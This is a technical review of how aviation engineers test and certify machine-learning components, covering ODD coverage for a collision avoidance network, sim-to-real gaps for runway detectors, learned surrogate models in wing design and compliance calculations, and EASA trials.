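Engineers first turn the operational design domain (ODD) into parameters with ranges. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) does this for a public dataset of runway images. Its ODD covers aircraft between 6,000 and 280 metres from the runway threshold, within 3 degrees of the centreline and on a descent path between 1.8 and 5.2 degrees. Some ranges depend on other parameters. For example, the aircraft may bank by up to 30 degrees when it is more than 4,500 metres away, but only up to 10 degrees within the last 2,500 metres. Without such dependencies, a program that generates scenarios would waste time on situations that never occur in normal flight.

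The program draws scenarios from these ranges, and engineers run the component on them in one of two ways. In offline testing, they feed it separate inputs and compare its outputs with the correct answers. In online testing, its outputs steer the simulated aircraft and so change the inputs it receives next. A detector that is slightly wrong in every frame might pass offline and still guide the aircraft off the centreline. *Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Needs Stronger Assurances Driven by Risks* (2021) reports that empirical studies found offline testing less effective than online testing at uncovering safety violations.

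Engineers then measure how much of the ODD the scenarios covered and examine the failures. They can add scenarios similar to a failure, retrain the network, or narrow the ODD, for instance by excluding approaches into a low sun. If they exclude those approaches, the aircraft needs another way to land in those conditions.

*Bayesian Data Augmentation for DNN Retraining with Binomial Outcomes* (Rasul and Yoon, 2026) automates the retraining of a drone's helipad detector. The drone attempts a fixed number of landings in a photorealistic simulator, and a program counts the successes. A statistical model then sets how strongly to vary the size and brightness of the training images in the next round. The drone's landings improved, but Rasul and Yoon measured this in the same simulator that had guided the training. Tests in a different simulator or real flights would be needed to show whether the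 detector had improved in general.

### Too many combinations

If an ODD has ten parameters and engineers divide each into five levels, there are 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. At one minute per scenario, a thousand computers would need about a week to run them all, or 58 years if the ODD had five more parameters.

A common shortcut is pairwise coverage, in which every value of each parameter occurs at least once with every value of each other parameter. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) say in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* that EASA's guidance anticipates this for ODD parameters. Two parameters with five levels each have 25 pairs of values, and a test can contain only one of them, so covering them all takes at least 25 tests. With ten parameters, each test also covers one pair of values for each of the other 44 pairs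 of parameters, which keeps the total low. Twenty-five tests are enough for up to six such parameters, and ten need a few dozen.

Pairwise coverage leaves most combinations of three values untested. Ten parameters with five levels each have 15,000 such combinations, and 25 tests can cover at most 3,000. The tests might include low sun on a wet runway, worn markings in low sun, and worn markings on a wet runway, but never all three conditions together. This gap is often acceptable in conventional software because many faults depend on only one or two settings. Each unit in a network combines many inputs, so there is less reason to expect the network's failures to depend on so few. Each level is also a range, so a test with the sun at 12 degrees may have to represent every height from 10 to 20 degrees.

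### Coverage of a collision avoidance system

In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) at DLR set the stricter goal of covering every relevant combination. Their test case is VerticalCAS, an experimental neural network system that advises a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft, the intruder.

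The system has five inputs: the intruder's relative altitude, the vertical speeds of both aircraft, the time until they are closest, and the previous advice. The team divided relative altitude into steps of 30 feet, vertical speed into steps of 200 feet per minute and time into steps of one second. With nine possible values for the previous advice, this gives

100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9 = 55,296,000 combinations.

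The team kept the intruder in level flight and ignored the previous advice, which left 192,000. It then excluded encounters in which the aircraft could not close the vertical gap in time. With τ seconds left, the largest gap that still matters is

h_max = min(1,500 ft, 100 ft + 53.3 ft/s · τ)

A vertical separation below 100 feet counts as a near collision here, and the aircraft's maximum vertical speed is 53.3 feet per second. So with ten seconds left, a gap above 633 feet cannot become a near collision. The team excluded encounters with larger gaps and those in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically, which left 76,416 combinations.

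The team compared these combinations with 1.97 million recorded states from earlier simulations, which covered only 2,001 of them, or 2.62%. The earlier simulations were not designed for coverage, but the result shows that a dataset's size is a poor measure of its coverage. The most useful output is the list of the other 74,415 combinations, because engineers can turn each into a new scenario.

Stefani and colleagues call their reduction conservative. The altitude limit is, because even the worst advice could not cause a near collision from beyond it. The claim is less convincing for aircraft that are moving apart vertically. Suppose the pilot's aircraft is 200 feet below the intruder and descending, 20 seconds before they are closest. The encounter is harmless unless the network wrongly advises a climb, and a test should check for that error. The largest reduction, by a factor of 288, came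 from fixing the intruder's vertical speed and ignoring the previous advice. Testing every remaining combination would still leave out climbing and descending intruders.

A combination counts as covered once one data point falls within it. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that this shows the tests reached the region, but not that the network behaved correctly there.

### Testing in the right proportions

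Tests can cover the whole ODD and still misrepresent how often each situation occurs. In their coverage-driven study, Stefani and colleagues therefore compare the distribution of each parameter in the data with a target distribution. Engineers should preferably derive the target from real flights. Without flight data, they can use a reference simulation, a physical argument or, failing these, expert judgement. Stefani and colleagues relied on expert judgement and engineering assumptions for their demonstration.

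EASA's guidance mentions the chi-squared test for such comparisons. Engineers divide the parameter's range into bins and calculate

χ² = Σ (Oᵢ − n·pᵢ)² / (n·pᵢ)

Here n is the number of data points, Oᵢ is the number in bin i, and pᵢ is the share that the target assigns to that bin. If the observed share in each bin stays the same and the amount of data doubles, χ² doubles too. With a very large dataset, the test therefore rejects the fit over even trivial differences. It rejected the fit for the time until closest approach, although the data matched the target almost perfectly.

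The team replaced the test with two measures that do not grow with the amount of data, the Kullback–Leibler divergence D and Cramér's V:

D = Σ pᵢ · ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) and V = √(χ²/n)

The share of the data in bin i is qᵢ. Both measures are zero for a perfect match. The team calls a match excellent if D is below 0.05 or V is below 0.1, and a failure if D reaches 0.5 or V reaches 0.4. These are the team's own guidelines, because EASA sets no limits. The team applied them to simulations of VerticalCAS and of a similar system that advises pilots to turn.

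| Parameter | Bins with data | D | Published V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until closest (climb/descend system) | 100% | 0.0002 | 0.0013 |
| Relative altitude (climb/descend system) | 90% | 1.04 | 0.17 |
| Own vertical speed (climb/descend system) | 64% | 1.55 | 0.24 |
| Distance to the other aircraft (turn system) | 100% | 0.024 | 0.021 |
| Relative heading (turn system) | 95% | 1.16 | 0.56 |

The altitude data filled 90% of the bins but clustered within 500 feet of zero, whereas the target was much broader. The target may have been too broad, since the team admits that realistic encounters also cluster at small altitude differences.

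The published values of V are probably too low. For small deviations, D is approximately V²/2, so the D of 0.024 for distance implies a V of about 0.22, not the published 0.021. The published values fit a formula that also divides χ² by the number of bins minus one, which makes V about ten times smaller when there are 100 bins. Without that division, V for relative altitude would be about 1.7, which would count as a failure instead of a good match, in agreement with D.

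### Deriving the ODD from recordings

These methods assume that somebody has already written a complete ODD. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, a third study from DLR, derive one from recorded data instead. Each recorded situation gets a bell-shaped score that is 1 at the recorded point and falls towards 0 with distance. The method combines the scores α₁ to α_N of all N recordings for a new situation x:

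α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) · (1 − α₂(x)) · … · (1 − α_N(x))

For example, if two nearby recordings each give a score of 0.5, the combined score is 0.75. The situation belongs to the ODD if its score exceeds a threshold. The team uses held-back recordings to set this threshold so that the ODD should wrongly exclude at most a chosen share of valid situations, such as 10%. If engineers know a situation is outside the ODD, the program narrows the nearby bells until that situation's score is low enough.

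The team tested the method on 622,110 recorded states of the climb/descend system, for which it knew the true ODD. More than 99% of the test points that the method accepted were in the true ODD. But the method accepted only 59% of the points that were in the true ODD, and 46% for the turn system, because the recordings did not cover large parts of the ODD.

A simpler method draws a convex hull, the tightest shape without dents that encloses all the data. When the team deliberately left a region out of the climb/descend data, the hull wrongly accepted 55% of the points there. The new method wrongly accepted 4%, which fell to about 0.6% after the team supplied points from that region as counterexamples.

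The derived ODD shows where data are plentiful, so it includes dangerous conditions if they occur in the recordings and excludes safe ones that don't. A company also cannot use it to check whether the same recordings are complete, because they are almost guaranteed to cover an ODD derived from them. The method is more useful for older systems without a written ODD, or for finding conditions that the experts forgot.

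### Directing tests towards harm

Most scenarios sampled at realistic frequencies are uneventful. In *Risk-Driven Testing and Certification in Simulated Environments* (2024), Michael Felderer of DLR proposes concentrating on the most harmful ones, an approach he calls risk-driven testing. Engineers estimate the likelihood and severity of each hazard and run most of their tests where the combined risk is highest.

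In Felderer's manufacturing example, a person and a robot arm share a workspace, and the robot relies on a learned vision component to stop safely when the person comes near. A search program varies the lighting and the speeds and waiting times of the person and the arm. After each simulated scenario, it calculates how close the arm came to the person and how fast they were moving relative to each other. It then uses the most dangerous scenarios as starting points for new ones.

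The researchers compared three search algorithms with random selection, using 20 runs of 400 scenarios for each configuration. All three found more failures than random selection. A genetic algorithm, which recombines parts of the most dangerous scenarios, found the most. The other two, an evolution strategy and simulated annealing, found a greater variety of failures. Variety can be more valuable than quantity because engineers learn little more from a hundred failures with the same cause than from one.

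The robot's speed influenced the outcome most, followed by the person's speed and the two waiting times. Lighting generally mattered less, so Felderer concludes that the vision component is fairly robust to it. That conclusion holds only for the diffuse lighting in the simulation. Direct glare could have a different effect.

In aviation, a search could minimise the distance between two aircraft in the same way. The share of simulated runs that fail would not estimate the failure rate in service, because the search is designed to find failures. It also targets only the type of harm it measures, so a search that minimises the distance between arm and person would be unlikely to reveal that the robot sometimes drops a heavy part.

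Felderer would eventually like to extend the idea to certification, so that authorities would assess a quantified risk from simulations of the whole design instead of deciding only whether each requirement is met. Felderer lists credibility with authorities among the unsolved problems.

### When the input is an image

A simulator can accurately calculate the few numbers that a collision avoidance network receives. A runway detector needs images, and synthetic images differ from real ones in their textures, light and camera noise, so a detector may perform differently on synthetic images even if they show the correct scene.

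A common measure of this gap is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). Researchers pass real and synthetic images through an image recognition network and record its internal values, called features. They then compare the averages μ and covariances Σ of the features in the real (r) and synthetic (s) sets:

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_s‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_s − 2(Σ_r Σ_s)^½)

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PASS*, point out that small samples distort the FID. A low FID also doesn't show that the synthetic images preserve each type of scene or include all the variation in the real ones. Alternatives such as the Kernel Inception Distance compare the features without assuming a normal distribution, but the result still depends on the network that extracts them. A distant runway occupies a small part of the picture, so errors in its markings may hardly affect a score for the whole image.

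Zhu and colleagues built PASS, a simulator of landing approaches, and devised a measure of how closely its images resemble real ones. They sorted images by whether the surroundings were coast, desert, mountains or city. A simulated image passes if it resembles real images from its own category more than those from at least two of the other three. In five selected calculations, 90 to 95% of the 404 simulated images passed, but in four of the five, fewer than half of the coastal images from the middle of the approach passed. Because the measure only compares how images look, it does not show whether a detector would find the runway equally well in simulated and real images. Zhu and colleagues do not present it as a safety threshold.

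The most direct check is to run the detector on real images. In *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, a study by Airbus and the French aerospace university ISAE-SUPAERO, Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on real images, images from the flight simulator X-Plane 12, or both. They tested each detector on 400 real images, 200 taken by day and 200 at night, from eight airports that were not in the training data. They scored the detectors by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher if a detector finds more runways, raises fewer false alarms and locates the runways more precisely.

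| Training images | Score by day | Score at night |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 real, all by day | 58.6 | 15.2 |
| 10,000 synthetic, half of them at night | 57.6 | 43.2 |
| Both | 66.8 | 43.4 |

Training on synthetic night images, with no real night images, almost tripled the score at night, but it was still far lower than the daytime score. No detector trained on real night images, so the experiment cannot show how much of this gap comes from using synthetic images and how much from the difficulty of seeing at night. The similar daytime scores also do not show that one synthetic image is as useful for training as one real image, because the synthetic set was ten times larger and covered 199 airports instead of 19, and every detector had previously trained on ordinary photographs.

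Bougacha and colleagues compared the five image sources in LARD 2.0, a dataset of about 110,000 images from three collections of satellite imagery and two flight simulators. They trained one detector on each source, one on each combination of four, and one on all five. The detector trained only on X-Plane did well on X-Plane images but poorly on the other four sources, which the team attributes to the simulator's runway models and textures. Training on all five sources gave the best average result.

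The LARD comparison used only synthetic test images, so it does not show which detector would perform best in reality. Poor transfer between simulators shows that a detector can come to depend on the appearance of one simulator, but it need not mean poor transfer to the real world. Chigot and colleagues also used X-Plane, and their detector performed well on real daytime images.

### Is a pilot's simulator valid for a network?

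Authorities have long approved flight simulators for training pilots, but that does not automatically make them suitable for testing networks. A simulation's credibility applies to a specific use, and a pilot and a network may use different parts of the same picture. A pilot recognises a runway by its shape, markings and lights, while a network may also respond to a repeated pattern in the simulated grass that no pilot would notice.

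The network's outputs on real and simulated versions of the same scene can match even when it is reacting to different things. *Quantifying Fidelity* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that steers 20 degrees to the left in both versions, reacting to a pedestrian in the real image and a road sign in the synthetic one. Safaei and colleagues therefore also compare which parts of the image determine the output. They search for the smallest change to the image that would alter the output and record which pixels had to change.

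*Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026), a later study of road images, used ten image generators to make synthetic counterparts of 96 real scenes and tested three perception systems on them, giving 2,880 cases. In 426 of these (15%), the synthetic image and the output seemed relatively faithful, but the pixels that decided the output differed more than usual. The study ranked the cases against one another, so the 15% is not an estimate of how often simulations mislead. The correlations are more informative. On scenes that the generators had not trained on, agreement between outputs had almost no correlation with agreement between the decisive pixels (−0.07 to −0.02).

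The method for finding decisive pixels is sometimes unreliable. For two of the three systems, different explanation methods disagreed too much to rank the generators. Safaei and colleagues reported in 2025 that they could adjust a generator to make the decisive pixels match better, but in 2026, using a different training method and a stricter test, they found no significant improvement. The comparison is therefore useful for finding suspicious cases, but not yet for approving a simulator.

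Suppose a company tests a runway detector on 200 real approaches and recreates each one in the simulator. The detector fails on ten real approaches and ten simulated ones, so the failure rates match. But if only one approach is in both groups, the simulator is poor at predicting which approaches cause failures. The company would then have little reason to trust the simulator in conditions where it had never flown.

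### Hazards that nobody put into the simulator

The best argument for simulation is that engineers can try rare and dangerous events without risk. They can put two aircraft on a collision course a million times. PASS can add birds in front of the runway, change the weather, or give the navigation system a wrong map while the aircraft follows exactly the same path. Real flights never repeat so precisely, but in simulation any difference in the result comes from the change the engineers made.

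The main objection is that a simulator contains only the hazards its developers thought of. If they forgot snow banks, no search algorithm can find the failures that snow banks cause. The simulator's limits can also influence the ODD. Bougacha and colleagues limited LARD 2.0 to good weather partly because some of their image sources cannot show night or bad weather. This is reasonable for a research dataset, but a company that did the same would be choosing its ODD to suit its simulator.

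Simulation can still reveal unexpected combinations of known hazards, such as birds in front of a low sun. Finding unknown hazards requires real flights. Engineers can then add each new hazard to the simulator as a parameter. Zhu and colleagues likewise say that their simulated data cannot replace validation with representative real flights.

EASA has set no threshold for data completeness, but it tried a way of checking it with the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace in 2023. According to Stefani and colleagues, EASA and Collins divided a simple ODD into a grid and judged by eye whether the data filled it. The third audit of Daedalean's traffic detector could set a first precedent for camera-based systems, but its outcome remains unpublished.

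## Learned surrogate models in design optimisation and compliance calculations

Design engineers often replace a simulator with a learned surrogate model. A surrogate is a fast approximation of a slow simulation, a large table or a physical measurement. Surrogates are older than deep learning, and in 2016 Biannic, Hardier and colleagues already called them very widespread in engineering (*Surrogate Models for Aircraft Flight Control*). Grihon reports in *Surrogate Models at Airbus* that the company builds them from measurements, runs them in place of computationally heavy simulations and uses them to offer its simulations to outside users.

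Most learned surrogate models never run on board an aircraft, but engineers base decisions on them. Of these decisions, the choice of a design depends on the models most heavily.

### A wing that has to lift itself

Suppose engineers want the wing that burns the least fuel. Part of the drag comes from producing lift, and for a given lift and speed it falls with the square of the span, so a wing that is 10% longer has about 17% less of it. But a longer wing bends more strongly at the root, needs thicker skins and weighs more. In disciplinary optimisation, engineers search for the best design within one discipline. Aerodynamicists working alone would keep lengthening this wing, and structural engineers would keep shortening it. Multidisciplinary optimisation combines their calculations in one problem:

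minimise fuel(x), subject to lift(x) = weight(x) and stress(x) ≤ allowable stress

Here x is the list of design variables, such as span and skin thickness. Fuel is the objective, and the other two conditions are constraints.

The aerodynamic and structural calculations are coupled because each uses the other's result. The lift must equal the total weight, which includes the wing, and the wing's weight depends on how much it has to lift. Suppose the rest of the aircraft weighs 60 tonnes, and the wing needs 1 tonne of structure plus 0.15 tonnes for every tonne of total weight. To carry 60 tonnes, the wing must weigh 10 tonnes. The total is then 70 tonnes, which requires a wing of 11.5 tonnes. Repeating the calculation gives 11.73 tonnes and then converges to 11.76. Stopping at the first answer would make the wing 15% too light for its load. Real wings also twist as they bend, which changes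 the lift and adds another feedback loop.

DLR's Virtual Product House has built a chain of linked design tools for flaps. In *Digital Multi-Disciplinary Design Process for Moveables at Virtual Product House*, Lange, Zakrzewski and colleagues use the air loads to size the flap's mechanism and drive, and the mechanism determines where the flap attaches in the structural model. They call the interfaces between disciplines the biggest challenge in many such projects. Their tools therefore share one file format for describing the aircraft, so a new tool needs a single interface instead of one for every other tool. To save computer time, they use a quick aerodynamic method to reject poor designs before running detailed simulations.

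With 20 design variables, a simple optimiser needs 21 evaluations per step, one for the current design and one for a small change in each variable. If the coupling takes four passes to settle in each evaluation and the search takes 50 steps, the total is 4,200 runs, which would take one computer about 17 months at three hours per run. Some simulation programs can calculate the effect of all the variables with much less computing time, but engineers also have to repeat the search for other loads, materials and layouts.

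### How engineers build a surrogate

Engineers first choose which designs to simulate. A grid with five values for each of 20 variables would have 95 trillion points, so they commonly use a Latin hypercube instead. For 200 runs, they divide the range of every variable into 200 slices and combine the slices at random, using each slice once. This spreads the values of each variable evenly, though it leaves most combinations untried.

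Next they fit a model to the results. A traditional choice is a Gaussian process, also called kriging, which assumes that similar designs have similar results. For each new design it gives a prediction μ and a standard deviation σ, which is close to zero at designs already simulated and grows with distance from them. Neural networks can fit more abrupt changes in the results. *SmOOD* (2022) compared the two on three measures of aircraft performance and found the networks more accurate. The difference was largest for time to climb, where the simulated cases ranged from failed take-offs to accelerated climbs. However, an ordinary neural network does not give a σ.

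To estimate the surrogate's error, engineers hold back some of the simulated designs as test data. If they have few simulations, they divide the data into, say, five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested on every part.

They then decide where to spend further runs. Sampling only where the surrogate is uncertain would waste effort on bad designs, and sampling only near the predicted best would miss better ones elsewhere. A common compromise is expected improvement:

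EI = (f_best − μ) · Φ(z) + σ · φ(z), with z = (f_best − μ)/σ

Here f_best is the lowest value simulated so far, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and φ is its density. Suppose the lightest wing so far weighs 10,000 kg. The surrogate predicts 9,950 kg for wing A, with a standard deviation of 20 kg, and 10,050 kg for wing B, with a standard deviation of 200 kg. The expected improvement is 50 kg for A and 57 kg for B. B will probably be heavier than the current best, but it is the slightly better candidate for the next run because it could also be much lighter.

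After each run, the engineers refit the surrogate. When the search stops improving, they analyse the chosen design with the full simulation.

### Why an optimiser finds the errors

The final check often shows that the chosen design is worse than the surrogate predicted, even if the surrogate did well in its tests. Suppose 100 wings all weigh exactly 10,000 kg, and the surrogate's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 100 kg. The optimiser picks the wing with the lowest predicted weight. On average, the lowest of 100 such predictions is 2.5 standard deviations below the true value, so the chosen wing looks 250 kg lighter than it is. This bias comes from the selection, since the surrogate's errors average zero across all the wings. With 10,000 candidates, the bias would be about 3.9 standard deviations.

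Real designs are not equally good, which makes the effect smaller. If their true weights are normally distributed with standard deviation t, the average bias for 100 designs is

2.5 · s² / √(s² + t²)

It is 1.8 times s when t equals s, and 0.8 times s when t is three times s. Neighbouring designs also tend to have similar errors, so 100 designs give fewer than 100 independent chances of a favourable error. But an optimiser usually moves towards the best designs, where the remaining differences are small, and often towards extreme ones, where the surrogate had few examples and its errors are larger. An ordinary test set reveals little of this problem because engineers choose its designs without regard to the surrogate's ratings.

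Errors in the constraints are more dangerous than errors in the objective. Underestimating weight increases fuel use, while underestimating stress can make a wing that would break look acceptable. The optimum usually lies at the stress limit, since spare strength adds unnecessary weight, so even a small error can put the wing over it. A design optimiser finds its surrogate's failures by accident and returns them as good designs, unlike the search algorithms that made a simulated robot arm approach a person, which were used to look for failures.

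Engineers have several remedies. One is a trust region, a limited neighbourhood around the current design that the optimiser may not leave. After each step, the full simulation evaluates the new design and the program calculates

ρ = actual improvement / predicted improvement

If the surrogate predicts a saving of 100 kg and the simulation shows only 20 kg, ρ is 0.2. A typical program then shrinks the region, and enlarges it again once ρ is close to 1. This method keeps the search near designs that the engineers have simulated, but it can settle on a local optimum and miss a better wing of a different shape.

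Engineers can also run the full simulation on the 20 most promising designs instead of only the apparent winner. This removes the surrogate's error from the final comparison, and adding the results to the training data improves the surrogate's accuracy for similar designs. Alternatively, they can add a margin. In the example with 100 equal wings, a margin of 2.5 s would be too small nearly half the time, and 95% confidence would require 3.3 s. This margin covers only the surrogate's error, so variation in materials and weather needs a separate allowance, which is the subject of robust design.

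### Surrogates that err on the safe side

For some quantities, only one direction of error is dangerous. Ducoffe (2022), of Airbus, gives the example of braking distance, which matters for systems that warn pilots they may run off the end of the runway. If the surrogate underestimates the distance, the crew may get no warning, whereas an overestimate may cause an unnecessary one. For this application, Ducoffe equates safety with overestimating the reference model.

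Training can penalise underestimates more heavily, but that alone doesn't rule them out. Gauffriau, Malgouyres and Ducoffe (2021), in *Overestimation learning with guarantees*, prove that their surrogate never underestimates, provided that the reference function never decreases when an input increases. Braking distance behaves this way with landing speed, for example. Suppose the reference program calculates 1,500 metres at 135 knots. The team would require the network to give at least 1,500 metres already at 130 knots. If the network never decreases either, it gives at least 1,500 metres everywhere between 130 and 135 knots, while the true distance there is at most 1,500. In general, for a box of inputs with lowest corner y and highest corner y′, every x in the box satisfies

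network(x) ≥ network(y) ≥ reference(y′) ≥ reference(x)

A network's output never decreases as its inputs increase if all its weights are zero or positive and its units use non-decreasing functions, so the team allows no negative weights. The trained network might still fail the middle condition at some corners. But the number of corners is finite, so the team can check them all and, if any fail, enlarge the network and retrain it.

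The team tried this on an aircraft simulation program with six inputs. The program's output is used in flight to decide whether a system may take an action. Overestimating the output means that the system acts less often, but only when it is safe to do so.

| Network | Typical error (root mean square) | Test points overestimated | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.3 | 65.1% | No |
| Ordinary, trained on values raised by 300 | 302.6 | 100% | No |
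| Safe-side | 309.3 | 100% | Yes |

The guarantee made the typical error 94 times as large, which Gauffriau and colleagues consider acceptable for the application. Most of the increase seems to come from the boxes, because the reference value was on average 263 higher at the top corner of a box than at the bottom corner. Smaller boxes would reduce this difference, but halving their width in all six dimensions would require 64 times as many reference values, or almost ten million instead of 150,000. The method therefore suits functions with few inputs. It also guarantees safety only relative to the reference program, so if that program underestimates the real distance, the network may too.

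Other Airbus work checks surrogates after training. *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance* (Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues, 2024) examines local stability, which requires the output to stay within set limits when the inputs change slightly. *Robustness Verification* (Ducoffe, 2024) also includes partial monotony among the properties required of surrogates, meaning that the output only rises or only falls as certain inputs increase. *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation* applies abstract interpretation, which calculates bounds on the output for whole ranges of inputs. Such proofs can show that a surrogate behaves sensibly between its training points, but a stable and monotonic surrogate may still be inaccurate.

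### A compliance calculation with 10,000 flights

In the uses described so far, final decisions have rested on the full simulation. A more ambitious use is to submit the surrogate's own output to the authority as evidence. This could apply to a fuel tank rule that requires some aircraft to have a system for pumping nitrogen-enriched air into the tanks to prevent explosions. The applicant has to simulate more than 10,000 flights under randomly varied conditions and calculate the fraction of time the fleet's tanks could ignite.

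In *Towards Trustworthy Surrogate Models for Augmenting Certification*, Heidari, Werthen-Brabants and colleagues at Ghent University and Boeing used 12,000 such flights to train and test neural networks. The team had earlier built a surrogate more than 10,000 times faster than the simulation. The new networks predict ten temperatures and nine oxygen levels for each minute of a flight. A minute counts as flammable if a temperature lies in the dangerous range and an oxygen level exceeds its limit.

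Averaging the predictions of several networks gave an accuracy of 99.973%. However, the published results imply that only about 0.7% of the minutes were flammable, so a model that never predicted flammability would be 99.3% accurate. It is more useful to know that the networks found 98.6% of the flammable minutes, and that 97.5% of the minutes they flagged were flammable.

However, the rule concerns the total number of flammable minutes, and the errors partly cancel in that total. The networks slightly overestimated the danger, flagging about 1% more minutes than were truly flammable. The team's older model was less accurate minute by minute, but its total was only 0.3% too low. An applicant could therefore meet an accuracy target for the fleet with a model that is often wrong about individual minutes, but nothing ensures that the errors would cancel in the same way for a different tank system.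 Heidari and colleagues can make the estimate more cautious by widening the temperature range and lowering the oxygen limit that they apply to the predictions.

They trained the networks on 9,000 of the flights, almost as many as one compliance analysis needs, so the surrogate would save little for a single design. It is more useful if engineers reuse it, for instance to explore many more flights, as long as these resemble the training data. Maintenance flights start with unusual oxygen levels. When the team left them out of the training data, the networks' predictions for those flights differed more from one another, which is a useful warning. But the networks were occasionally overconfident, and the team calls its work an initial step.

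### What EASA's own trial found

EASA commissioned the MODEL-SI project from the Zurich University of Applied Sciences to test whether partly learned simulations could help certify electric aircraft that take off vertically. The test case was the Skiron-X, a 22 kg drone with four lifting propellers and one pusher. Its front propellers disturb the air that reaches the wing and rear propellers, an effect that simple formulas leave out. According to EASA's *MODEL-SI Workshop #2* (2024), such a formula takes seconds per case, a medium-fidelity simulation of the wake takes a few hours, and a high-fidelity simulation of the airflow takes a week. The project's earlier *Review of existing literature and identification of digital solutions* (Pedrioli, 2023) had concluded that there are too many cases for high-fidelity simulation alone to be practical.

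In *Flight Simulation Model of a Multi-Fidelity Digital Twin of an eVTOL Drone*, Pedrioli, Vaiuso and colleagues combined about 2,000 lower-fidelity calculations, which took little computing time, with 60 medium-fidelity simulations. They first trained a neural network on the lower-fidelity results to predict thrust and torque from airspeed, flow direction and propeller speeds. They then froze part of the network and trained the rest on the medium-fidelity results. Each weight in the network is a probability distribution instead of a single number, so repeated predictions differ slightly, and their spread estimates the uncertainty. The team compared the network with co-kriging, a Gaussian process for data of several fidelities.

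| Model | Average error, July 2024 | Average error, November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Network, cheap data only | 8.5% | 4.9% |
| Network, medium-fidelity data only | 6.4% | 10.8% |
| Network, both | 1.8% | 3.1% |
| Co-kriging, both | 5.9% | 3.9% |

Combining the data helped in both evaluations, but the network's lead over co-kriging shrank from 4.1 percentage points to 0.8. The November figures, from EASA's *MODEL-SI Final dissemination event* (2024), are averages over five splits of the data, so they are more reliable than figures from a single split. Such large changes suggest that 60 good examples are too few to rank the methods with confidence.

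These percentages measure how closely the surrogate matches its training simulations, not how accurately it predicts the drone's behaviour. In one comparison, the medium-fidelity simulation predicted 9 to 18% less thrust for the front propeller than three detailed airflow simulations did. A surrogate that matched the medium-fidelity simulation perfectly would differ from the detailed ones by the same amount.

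The uncertainty estimate sometimes stayed the same while the error grew, so it could fail to warn engineers when they needed it. The usual method for finding a steady flight condition requires a model that always gives the same output for the same input, so the project team had to adapt it to a network whose outputs vary. The network also made the flight simulation much slower than the simple formulas had, and in some conditions the simulation could no longer run in real time. The team concluded that such models must become more reliable before they can be used in certification.

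Pedrazzini, Pedrioli and colleagues (2024) also looked for rules that such a model could follow. They examined EASA's accepted methods for showing that a vertical take-off aircraft will not vibrate dangerously in the airflow, and summed up the result as "Everything is gap!" The methods do not require applicants to provide any information about machine learning. *Regulation Guidance with AI*, which gives the contractor's views rather than EASA's, recommends stability tests, data from failure conditions and a stated uncertainty for every output. It adds that EASA's concept paper helps to build trustworthy processes, "but not the products".

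### A formula that engineers can inspect

If a neural network is hard to check between its test points, engineers can choose a simpler kind of model. Symbolic regression searches combinations of elementary functions, such as powers and cosines, for a short formula that fits the data. *Validation of a Machine Learning Model for Certification Using Symbolic Regression* (2025), from the University of Stuttgart, combines it with a "behaviour envelope", a list of properties that experts expect from the physics.

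The example is the sink rate of a Mini-Nimbus sailplane at different airspeeds. With rounded coefficients, the search found this formula for the sink rate in metres per second at airspeed v in kilometres per hour:

sink rate = 1.032 / (cos((v/190)^−1.282 − 2.913) + 0.732)

The model's typical error is 0.8% of the average sink rate, compared with 0.7% for a small neural network and 1% for a formula derived from physics. These differences mean little because the measurements themselves are uncertain by 2 to 5%. The researchers had too few data points to reserve any for testing, so they measured all three errors on the data used for fitting.

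They then checked the envelope with ordinary calculus. The curve must have no breaks between 67.5 and 190 km/h, the range of the data. It would break only if its denominator reached zero, which requires the expression inside the cosine to equal about ±2.39 or certain values further from zero. In this speed range the expression stays between −1.91 and 0.86, so the curve has no breaks. The sink rate has a single minimum, as it should, at 82.6 km/h. The best glide ratio (distance flown per unit of height lost) is 41.5, within the range of 25 to 70 that the researchers took from an old wooden glider and the best modern one. It occurs at 97.2 km/h, above the speed of minimum sink, as flight physics requires.

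This check provides evidence about the model's behaviour between measurements, and a reviewer can repeat it by hand. It excludes absurd curves but not moderately wrong ones, since a formula that gave a best glide ratio of 30 would also pass. The study's conclusion that the model is valid therefore also depends on the measured points. The example has only one input, and a formula for a whole aircraft could be too long to analyse this way. The researchers propose a larger system as the next step. Experts must also know what shape to expect, which is hardest in conditions such as the stall, where the physics is least certain.

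Grihon reports that Airbus has introduced its own validation methods and processes for surrogates, in line with the draft industry standard and EASA's concept paper. But there is still no common standard for validating surrogates. Lacasa, Pardo and colleagues (2025) write in *Towards certification* that nobody has clearly defined a certifiable way to validate an industrial surrogate. They propose a ten-step procedure that combines deep learning, optimisation and statistics.

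### Check the answer or qualify the tool

EASA's position is that a tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, which offers a way around the problem. How this applies to a surrogate depends on how engineers use it.

| Use of the surrogate | Possible effect of an error | Available safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests a wing shape | A heavier wing or wasted time | Full analysis of the final shape |
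| Selects load cases for full analysis | Nobody analyses the most dangerous case | Safe-side surrogate, or a sample of the excluded cases |
| Supplies stresses for a compliance report | A weak part passes | Full analysis of every result, or qualification |
| Estimates braking distance in flight | The warning comes too late | Assurance as an onboard component |

Checking a surrogate's predictions works best when the surrogate makes many predictions but the engineers need only one of them. An optimiser may evaluate 100,000 wing designs, but the company builds only one, which it can analyse fully. If the surrogate wrongly rejected a better design, the aircraft will be less efficient than it could have been, but no less safe.

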